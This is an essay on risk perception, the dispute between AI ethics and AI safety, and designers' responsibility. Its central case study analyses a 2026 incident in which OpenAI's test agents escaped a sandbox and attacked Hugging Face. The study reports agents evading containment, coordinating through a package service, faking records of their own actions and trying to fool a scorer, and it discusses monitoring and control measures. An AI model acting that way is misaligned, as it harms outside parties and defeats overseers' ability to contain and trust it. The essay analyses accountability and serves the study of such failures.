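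The Yale law professor Dan Kahan thinks the questionnaire was at fault. It scored each outlook separately, so the same person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory makes no prediction about such a person. He replaced it with two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. He also dropped the fatalists, because he could not see how fatalism could be a group's way of life.

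Kahan and his colleagues then ran experiments. In one, some participants read the same short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits of nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about, while others received no information. Outlook made little difference among those who had read nothing. Among the readers, people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were keener on the technology, and people who favoured equality and community were more worried by it. In another experiment, participants read about an invented scientist with excellent qualifications. They were much more willing to accept him as an expert on climate change or nuclear waste if he took the position common among people with their outlook.

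These experiments are better evidence than the surveys because they show people with different outlooks drawing opposite conclusions from the same information. However, the researchers could randomly assign only the information, so party loyalty or religion might explain some of the difference that appears to come from outlook. A much larger body of research on climate change has the same limitation. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, by Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, combined 25 polls and 171 studies from 56 nations and found that values, worldviews and politics predicted belief in climate change better than education or experience of extreme weather did.

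A person's outlook therefore seems to predict only weakly how frightened they are in general, and to predict better which side they will take once a danger becomes politically disputed.

Some followers of Douglas hold that outlooks belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move from one institution to another. Kahan doubts this, but he has described a test that would move people at random between places such as a nuclear plant, a university and a trading floor to see whether their fears change. As far as he knew, nobody had tried it. If the followers are right, an engineer could become less worried about AI by joining a company that builds it, without learning anything new about the danger.

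### Real dangers and social choices

A common objection is that this theory makes all dangers imaginary. Adams almost invites the objection by writing that "all risk is perceived", on the grounds that the future exists only in the imagination. But for a man who worked with asbestos in 1950, lung disease was also in the future, and it killed him whether or not anybody had imagined it. Adams himself says that medical statisticians exposed the dangers of asbestos and smoking against the resistance of the industries that profited from them, so those dangers existed before the statisticians found them.

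The theory requires only that evidence can establish the size of a danger without settling whether the next inspector or research grant should go toward it. The reason a person fears something also doesn't show whether the fear is correct. A resident of Altenstadt who already hated the owner of the lead crystal factory might have been the first to notice the white dust, but the dust would still have contained lead and arsenic.

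Douglas and Wildavsky can fairly be criticised for applying their theory mostly to people who feared pollution, since it applies equally to people who dismissed the danger. As Kahan explains, individualists have a motive to reject warnings about industry because accepting them would lead to restrictions on commerce.

### The quarrel over AI

People who study AI disagree about which of its dangers deserve attention. One camp, usually called *AI ethics*, concentrates on harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Much of the other camp, *AI safety*, worries most about a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control or help somebody kill a great many people. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss defining AI safety simply as work to prevent or reduce any harm that AI systems cause, which would cover both camps' concerns. They find that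 this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk.

The case for putting present harms first begins with the victims, who already exist. The patients whose needs an American healthcare program underestimated were ill at the time, and someone could have helped them. Critics add that the other camp's fears come from a small and inward-looking group. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied that group in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and her colleagues describe four activities that hold it together:

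- web forums and career advice that draw in students
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- research papers on how to make AI safe
- competitions with cash prizes

They argue that these activities reinforce one another and spread the group's ideas into companies, universities and government. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund also helped by making grants in 2022 to many of the people and organisations involved, before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. Kroll and colleagues cite this research when they reject talk of risk "from AI" altogether.

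The research suggests a reason to distrust agreement within the group. If five forecasters have read the same forum posts and advised one another's students, their similar estimates may provide little more evidence than one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about catastrophe avoided academia's problems by building their own institutions outside universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

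Other critics ask who gains from talk of catastrophe. An article in Salon in September 2026 called such talk self-flattery that also attracts investors, because it makes the product sound powerful. It noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned energy companies about AI attacks on the electricity grid while trying to sell them his company's products. It also accused companies of taking credit when a model does well and describing it as a force of nature when it does damage. With poorer countries in mind, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* argues that rich people's fears for the future draw attention away from people who are suffering now.

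These are serious points about attention and money, but they don't show that the fear is mistaken. Ahmed's description of AI safety is rather like Douglas and Wildavsky's description of environmental groups, and it has the same limit. The AI safety community may also be less united than it appears from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in the field, found that they disagreed on many important questions.

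The charge of self-interest fits some people better than others. A warning is more believable when the speaker would lose something if people acted on it. Altman's warning to the energy companies could have brought OpenAI business. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same month, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", which seems unlikely to have helped Anthropic raise money.

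People who think catastrophe is the neglected danger emphasize how bad it would be. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The argument answers a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing, and in one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and says the company does not yet have a plan for making far more capable AI safe.

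These numbers are guesses, and any disaster that somebody could invent would clear a low bar, so the argument also needs some evidence that this disaster is possible. Its supporters now point to events in 2026, of which the July break-in at Hugging Face is the best known. In September three researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, reported that in May OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes shared software, and that nobody had disclosed the attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the report a bombshell.

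Another argument is that nobody could learn from an extinction afterward. Airlines became safe by studying crashes, and a bank can repair a biased lending program after someone complains, but people would have to deal with the danger of extinction before they had a single example of it. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory also supports this side, because a society can easily overlook a danger that has no victims yet.

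The incidents make it hard to keep calling loss of control purely hypothetical, as some critics did in 2023. They don't show that AI could kill everyone, which would take far more than breaking into a software service. People also interpret the incidents much as Kahan's participants interpreted the page on nanotechnology. Those who fear catastrophe see agents slipping out of human control. Salon blames companies for failing to put proper limits on their tests, and says nobody can blame the machine for that. Both descriptions can be true of the same attack, and both lead people to demand that companies contain their agents better.

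The people in this dispute do not fit neatly into the four outlooks. Critics who blame rich companies sound egalitarian, but those who fear extinction also share the egalitarian picture of the world as a ball balanced on an upturned cup. Many of them also want expert tests and licences, which are the hierarchist's remedy. The broader claim that people choose their dangers and their culprits together fits the dispute better than the four outlooks do.

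In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) propose shifting attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is built into society, since any future with AI has to start from there. This would not satisfy someone who expects a sudden catastrophe, but the kind of permissions that let an agent delete a patient's records today would also let a more dangerous agent do greater harm.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

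The critics' claim that one fear crowds out the other is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to four groups. Three of the groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about AI as a threat to human existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

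Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who had read about it should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
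| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

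Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only the first is statistically clear. The one negative effect, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. It would have been good evidence for the critics if it had been repeated, but the larger third study found no drop. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

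*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an article on the forum LessWrong, treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi's experiments answer the claim about the public's concern but leave the claim about budgets open. They measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics mostly worry about grants, newspaper space and legislators' time over several years. Although people can fear a second risk without fearing the first any less, a foundation cannot give the same money to two causes.

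Warnings of extinction may not help the people who issue them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced a lasting public movement. When the study tested messages on 1,063 people, concern rose more when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### What designers owe people with other fears

When developers choose what to test, they also choose which dangers to worry about. They might check whether a model could help make a weapon without thinking to check whether deaf callers hang up on the booking agent. The people who draw up lists of tests tend to have similar educations and work for the same employer, so they are likely to overlook the same things. One easy precaution is to consider what an egalitarian, an individualist, a hierarchist and a fatalist would each complain about. It is better still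 to ask patients and clerks, who can answer from experience.

Designers don't have to agree with every fear people have about their technology. If a caller is afraid that the booking agent will give him radiation sickness, the hospital should explain why it can't, but need not run a trial. But designers should not assume that a fear they don't share comes from ignorance. Marris, Langford and Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, note that decision makers often despair of public attitudes to risk, although research has shown that these attitudes are not irrational. A clerk who fears for her job more than for human survival may be right that her job is the one the hospital's managers are about to decide on.

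People trust experts who seem to share their values, so a developer's assurances will mostly convince people who already like the developer. The developer should therefore let outsiders with different loyalties, including people who expect to find something wrong, examine its evidence.

Designers have duties beyond preventing the risk they fear most. A researcher may reasonably decide that extinction is the worst danger and spend her career on it, but if she also signs off on the booking agent, she has to find out why the deaf callers are hanging up.

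## Was a serious AI accident preventable? The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Both sides in the debate over AI cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. Over a weekend, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's internal systems, although nobody had told them to. The case is useful for comparing explanations of accidents because OpenAI later published the dates of the warnings it received and of some of its staff's decisions.

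The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of source code. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions. The incident was serious mainly because of what an intruder with that access could have done.

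### The warnings and the decisions

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, a computer environment cut off from the internet, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. All of the agents could fetch software packages from an internal service, and they turned that service into a message board and a way onto the internet.

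The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI.

| Date | What happened | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, agents whose tasks needed files they could not get began leaving one another notes on the package service | OpenAI reports no response |
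| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no shutdown |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the run |
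| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found the administrator-level break-in | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes it had found |
| 7 July | | OpenAI approved a restart, and researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started new message boards | OpenAI did not notice for 11 days |
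| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the break-in | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to connect the two events | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |
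| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives, finding the last active version on 29 July |

The attack had mostly ended before Hugging Face stopped it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the ones that had been coordinating the others. METR thinks some outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack yet.

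*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 days from the sighting on 26 May to the final shutdown. Its timeline mistakenly lists 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages under 27 June, which makes the June decision look worse than it was. METR counted those messages between 8 and 13 July, on a board that did not exist in June.

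### An unforeseen combination

OpenAI's report describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its assignment. This is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. OpenAI used the package service partly as a precaution, so that agents would not contact public software sites directly, but it became their route to the internet. Similarly, the extra piece of zirconium that blocked the coolant in the Fermi reactor had been added as a precaution.

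The repair in early July also supports Perrow's argument. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but agents found another less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

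But the combination was no longer new in July. Agents had already met impossible tasks, left notes and reached the internet in May. The tasks were a known weakness too, since the creators of ExploitGym had warned that some were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there:

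(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Removing all 198 tasks would have had a drawback, because a task that no model has solved may be the one that shows a new model is more capable. OpenAI could instead have run them separately, with fewer agents and closer supervision.

The system also became tightly coupled only once the attack had begun. On 11 July, hundreds of agents joined within hours of the first success, too fast for a person to follow. Before that, OpenAI had 46 days to act after its staff first saw the problem, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had minutes. Perrow refused to call Bhopal or Challenger a system accident because people had made large, avoidable mistakes, and he would probably have excluded this case for the same reason.

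### Who knew about the message board

Vaughan's theory predicts that staff will notice something odd, analyse it, and decide that it is normal. The advice of 27 June looks like an example. The responders knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and to move around the network, and they let the run continue. Strange network traffic is easy to explain away in a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to be hacking something. The responders may have thought this way, but their reasoning is not public.

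The response on 5 July fits the theory less well, because OpenAI did not treat the matter as routine. It opened a security incident and took the service offline. However, it seems to have treated the problem as a software fault. It reported the fault to the software's maker on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. If staff had described the same facts as agents working together to get out, they would have had a reason to keep the tests stopped until they understood why the agents were doing it.

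OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point, or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had seen it in June. This is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it explains more of the case than normalization of deviance does. The people who saw the board in May may not have been those on call in June, in which case no single group gradually lowered its standards the way the shuttle's booster team did.

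David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has criticised the company's safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic. His criticism gives investigators a reason to examine that culture, but they would still need the messages staff sent on 27 June to know why the run continued.

### Whether OpenAI could reasonably trust the sandbox

Downer would say the break-in happened because OpenAI held a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. OpenAI had two such beliefs: that agents without direct internet access would stay inside, and that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. OpenAI wrote in its report that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and the agents did use flaws in the package software that nobody had known about.

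This defence is fairly good for April but poor for July. By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, talk to one another, and take over the service meant to help contain them. OpenAI was in a better position than the people who let the Comet fly again, because it had found a fault and fixed it. But it had no good evidence that the agents would not find another fault.

The number of agents made this much more likely. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out. If the company launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

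1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Restarting with 200 agents would have been much safer but a poor test, because on the same assumption there was only a 2% chance that any of them would escape. Looking for escape attempts would have been more informative. METR's first agents started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages through the package service by 17:00 the next day. Anyone who had checked the service for messages during the first day would probably have found them, about two and a half days before the break-in began. OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, before the tests resumed, though it does not identify who or what made them.

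The break-in was therefore probably preventable, and the restart was the clearest opportunity. Whoever approved the restart had a duty to find out why, as well as how, agents had taken over the service. How much blame that person deserves depends on what colleagues had told them. Someone who knew about the message board and approved tens of thousands of new agents deserves much more blame than someone who had heard only about a software fault.

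### OpenAI's account of its errors

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It had monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less in research and testing. Its safeguards also depended too much on one another. It is now writing rules about who may pause a test during such an incident, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

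OpenAI also found a cause in the research model's training, which had rewarded agents for completing tasks by unintended means. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it, and received full credit. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents began to probe in this way more often and to share forbidden information more often. Some of this training took place while the improvised message board was available, so OpenAI's failure to act in May may have contributed to the agents' conduct in July, which the company failed to contain.

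OpenAI claims that its present system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after it knew what to look for. An alert also does not stop an activity by itself, as the one on 27 June showed. A new rule about alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under this rule, the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had to prove that a launch was dangerous.

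The second claim is that the instructions and software that customers' agents run with can make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer, though OpenAI calls the experiments behind it preliminary. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. Seven might never have formed a working group, but a single agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.

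### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Elish's work on the moral crumple zone suggests that a person close to the machine would take the blame. The obvious candidates are the staff who were on call on 27 June. OpenAI's report mentions their advice but doesn't name them, and much of the public argument has been about the agents instead. Both critics and AI companies call the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned".

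Nguyen and colleagues think this language protects OpenAI. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions and do not show that the machine has intentions of its own. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents, and they warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour may build the company's defence for it. They overstate one point when they say that OpenAI admitted in its report to deliberately loosening the rules for certain work. OpenAI wrote only that some tasks needed more access than others and that the restrictions varied accordingly.

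Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, think the agents' conduct is the main problem. METR found plenty of evidence for this view. Each agent had instructions to use one particular security flaw and a warning that other methods would fail. METR read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents faked records of their own actions, though the fakes it found were small trials.

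METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. They had already worked out the answers that would have earned them full marks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had got those answers. OpenAI had never switched on any such check. OpenAI's own report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions.

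Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is compatible with METR's findings, since an agent can break into a system to read a file without trying to damage anything. But Carreira's remark does not show that the agents failed to recognise the break-in as forbidden.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a position between the two. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods of control would have prevented this incident. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they deny that controlling agents is a solved problem, because the methods will have to improve as the agents do. They would spend the next dollar on control rather than alignment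 because they expect it to achieve more there. They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

Alignment researchers reply that control will get harder if agents learn to reason covertly. The investigators could follow this attack largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

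Kapoor and Narayanan are right about this incident, but they separate control from alignment more sharply than the evidence supports. OpenAI's poor control in May let agents practise getting around restrictions during training, which rewarded some of them for it. Better control would have stopped the break-in and probably also produced a less troublesome model.

Calling the agents "rogue" implies that they acted against their instructions, which is true, and that nobody could have stopped them, which is unsupported. People who fail to contain an agent are responsible for what it does. Investigators still need to know that the agents acted against their instructions, because future safeguards will have to deal with that behavior, and calling the break-in an ordinary failure of safeguards leaves it out.

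### What the inquiries have yet to establish

Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything the public knows comes from four sources: OpenAI's report, METR's report, Hugging Face's account, and a conference talk by OpenAI's security staff. METR's report is the most detailed, but it covers the agents much better than the people. METR and OpenAI agreed that it would address seven questions, nearly all about the models and what they did. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident, and how the models' conduct arose in training. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the report, though METR writes that the report discloses any important removals.

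METR could not run the research model itself. It had six days to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR caught several errors in Sol's work and could not rule out that Sol had misled it.

Government inquiries could examine the human decisions. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Other lawmakers made separate requests (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). As of 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues also listed inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and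 Florida. These inquiries had added little to the public account by then. Investigators may also want to hear from three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after they raised alarms about its internal processes.

Different evidence would bear on each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable interaction (Perrow) | Other developers had the same weaknesses, took more care, and still had escapes | Removing one known weakness, such as the impossible tasks, prevents the attack |
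| Warnings reclassified as routine (Vaughan) | Messages from May and June in which staff call the activity normal for such tests | Staff called it dangerous and a manager overruled them |
| A reasonable false belief (Downer) | Tests before the restart that gave good grounds for trusting the rebuilt service | Nobody tested it, or somebody warned that it would fail |
| Blame shifted away from those in charge (Elish) | OpenAI punishes on-call staff, or blames the model, for a decision that executives made | Investigators identify who approved the restart, and that person answers for it |

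The messages would probably be more informative than the experiments, because the main uncertainty is what people knew on 27 June and 7 July. If a manager overruled a clear warning, Perrow's emphasis on power would explain the decision better than Vaughan's emphasis on culture, as Perrow thought it did for Challenger.

The experiments matter more for the dispute with alignment researchers. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Investigators could also retrain the models without parts of that data to see which parts produced the conduct. If agents stopped attacking outside systems once their tasks were possible and their instructions were clearer, companies could fix most of the problem by changing how they set up their tests. If the attacks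 continued under many different conditions, companies would still need well-run tests, but those tests would have to contain a model that keeps trying to get out.

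## How much can an individual designer do?

Few designers make a decision as important as the one to restart OpenAI's tests in July 2026. Most write one component or run one test, and if they dislike the project they can object, refuse or leave. Some of the best research on what these choices achieve is about people who designed nuclear weapons.

### Conscience in the weapons laboratories

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson went to Livermore, California, in the late 1980s to study one of the two laboratories that designed American nuclear warheads. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons and wanted to know how the designers lived with their work. He could not enter the classified areas, so he interviewed scientists at length and took part in town life.

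*Nuclear Rites* (1996) reported that the nuclear weapons scientists it described had thought about the ethics of their work, and that many were political liberals. They generally believed that nuclear weapons existed to prevent war, because no country would attack another that could destroy it in return. If that is right, a designer who makes a more reliable warhead helps keep the peace.

Recruits picked up this belief while they learned the trade. They could not discuss the details of their work at home, so their colleagues' judgment came to matter most. Taking part in a nuclear test in the Nevada desert served as an initiation. If the device performed as predicted, the designer gained standing in the laboratory and became more confident that people could control these weapons.

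Gusterson's findings complicate the advice that designers should simply follow their consciences, because the workplace had helped to form the consciences of the people he studied. He could not show how much, since people who thought the work was wrong seldom applied. Some AI companies have a comparable belief, that dangerous models are safer in the hands of careful developers. Either belief may be true, but an employee who discusses it only with colleagues will have difficulty finding out.

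J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs, had far more influence than any recruit. In *Oppenheimer: The Tragic Intellect* (2006), the sociologist Charles Thorpe examined how he gained and lost that influence. Oppenheimer's authority depended on keeping the trust of both the army and the scientists, and he did little to encourage political argument in the laboratory. When the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting about what the bomb would do to civilisation, Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it. In June 1945 he and three other senior scientists advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb in the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems it raised.

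In 1949 Oppenheimer did take a political position, when he chaired a committee that advised against a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and in 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined his opposition at length. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb a few months before Truman's decision, so he might have ignored any adviser. Still, Oppenheimer's expertise gave him a great deal of power over how to build a weapon and much less over whether to build one.

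### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project only because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that it would not. His departure did not noticeably delay the work, which seems to support what many designers say when someone questions their job, that somebody else would do the work if they refused.

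Dennis Thompson's reply, that this excuse would clear everyone in turn, concerns blame. As a prediction about what happens next, the argument can still be correct. It is valid when four conditions hold:

- Somebody else is able and willing to do the job.
- The newcomer can learn it quickly.
- The newcomer would make the same decisions about safety.
- The refusal has no effect on anybody else.

Rotblat's case met all four conditions. Los Alamos had many other physicists. The security officers had asked him not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them.

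The second condition is a matter of degree. Suppose one engineer leaves a team of ten, and six months pass before a replacement is fully useful. The team loses:

1/10 × 6/12 = 5% of a year's work, or about 18 days

An 18-day delay is small but not zero. If five of the ten leave together, the delay is probably more than five times as long, because fewer people remain to teach the newcomers.

How much an individual designer can do depends on how much of the work exists only in people's heads. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995). *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people cannot fully write down and mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. The designers had computer programs that simulated an explosion, but the programs simplified the physics, and designers needed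 years of experience to judge when to trust them. Few people had that experience, and many of them were nearing retirement.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long different countries took to build their first bomb. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of that bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but didn't test its own until August 1949. Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both later programmes took longer than the first, which suggests that a design on paper is not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill would die out, and a government that wanted the weapons back would have to do something like reinvent them.

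The comparison of dates is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet programme was short of uranium and Britain was short of money. A later case supports the conclusion more directly. When the United States set out to refurbish one of its warheads in the 2000s, it needed a material code-named Fogbank, last made in the 1980s. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, officials had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The government eventually made the material again, after years of delay and at great expense.

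This implies that the argument "someone else will do it" is weakest when few people have the skill and they leave together. Warhead design was concentrated in two American laboratories. In AI, several companies have people who can train a leading model, and researchers take their know-how with them when they move between companies. One engineer's resignation therefore removes little expertise from the industry, although it may set back a team.

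The third condition fails more often, especially for people who work on safety. An evaluator who insists on testing a hospital's booking agent with confused callers will find problems that a less stubborn successor would miss. But someone who stays at a company "to make it safer" achieves as little by staying as by resigning if a replacement would have run the same tests.

### How AI practitioners see their duty

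Several research teams have asked people who build AI what they think they are responsible for. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. They did not define ethics for the interviewees, so that the answers would show what each person meant by it.

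The interviewees described a sequence in which lawmakers, employers and clients set the requirements, practitioners build a system to meet them, and users and the system then behave in ways nobody planned. One said that people in an organisation worry first about whether something is legal, because "is it ethical?" is too nebulous. Another called their employer "highly, highly ethical" but could not remember what the company's motto stood for.

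The practitioners also said that clients had the power to decide, but only the practitioners understood the technology. One said that someone is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Another said that accountability never came up with clients because they did not know enough to ask.

This second imbalance gives designers more influence than many of them claimed. If a client cannot tell a careful method from a quick one, the designer chooses between them. One interviewee admitted to settling for a modest improvement because they had only an afternoon for it. A designer in that position may not be able to refuse the project, but can tell the client in plain words what the quick method is likely to get wrong.

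David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (first released in 2022). All but one were men, and they came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. They readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone else in the supply chain should deal with it. A man who built general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machinery, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation software thought the client who deployed it should deal with any bias. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers kept him away from those customers.

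Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to *modularity*, dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing what is inside them. Engineers can then work quickly and fix faults separately, but they also learn to treat whatever lies outside their part as out of scope. The engineers reasonably believed that they had more control over harm the closer they were to a finished product. But the translation engineer had chosen which existing components to use, and he described that choice as though nobody had made it.

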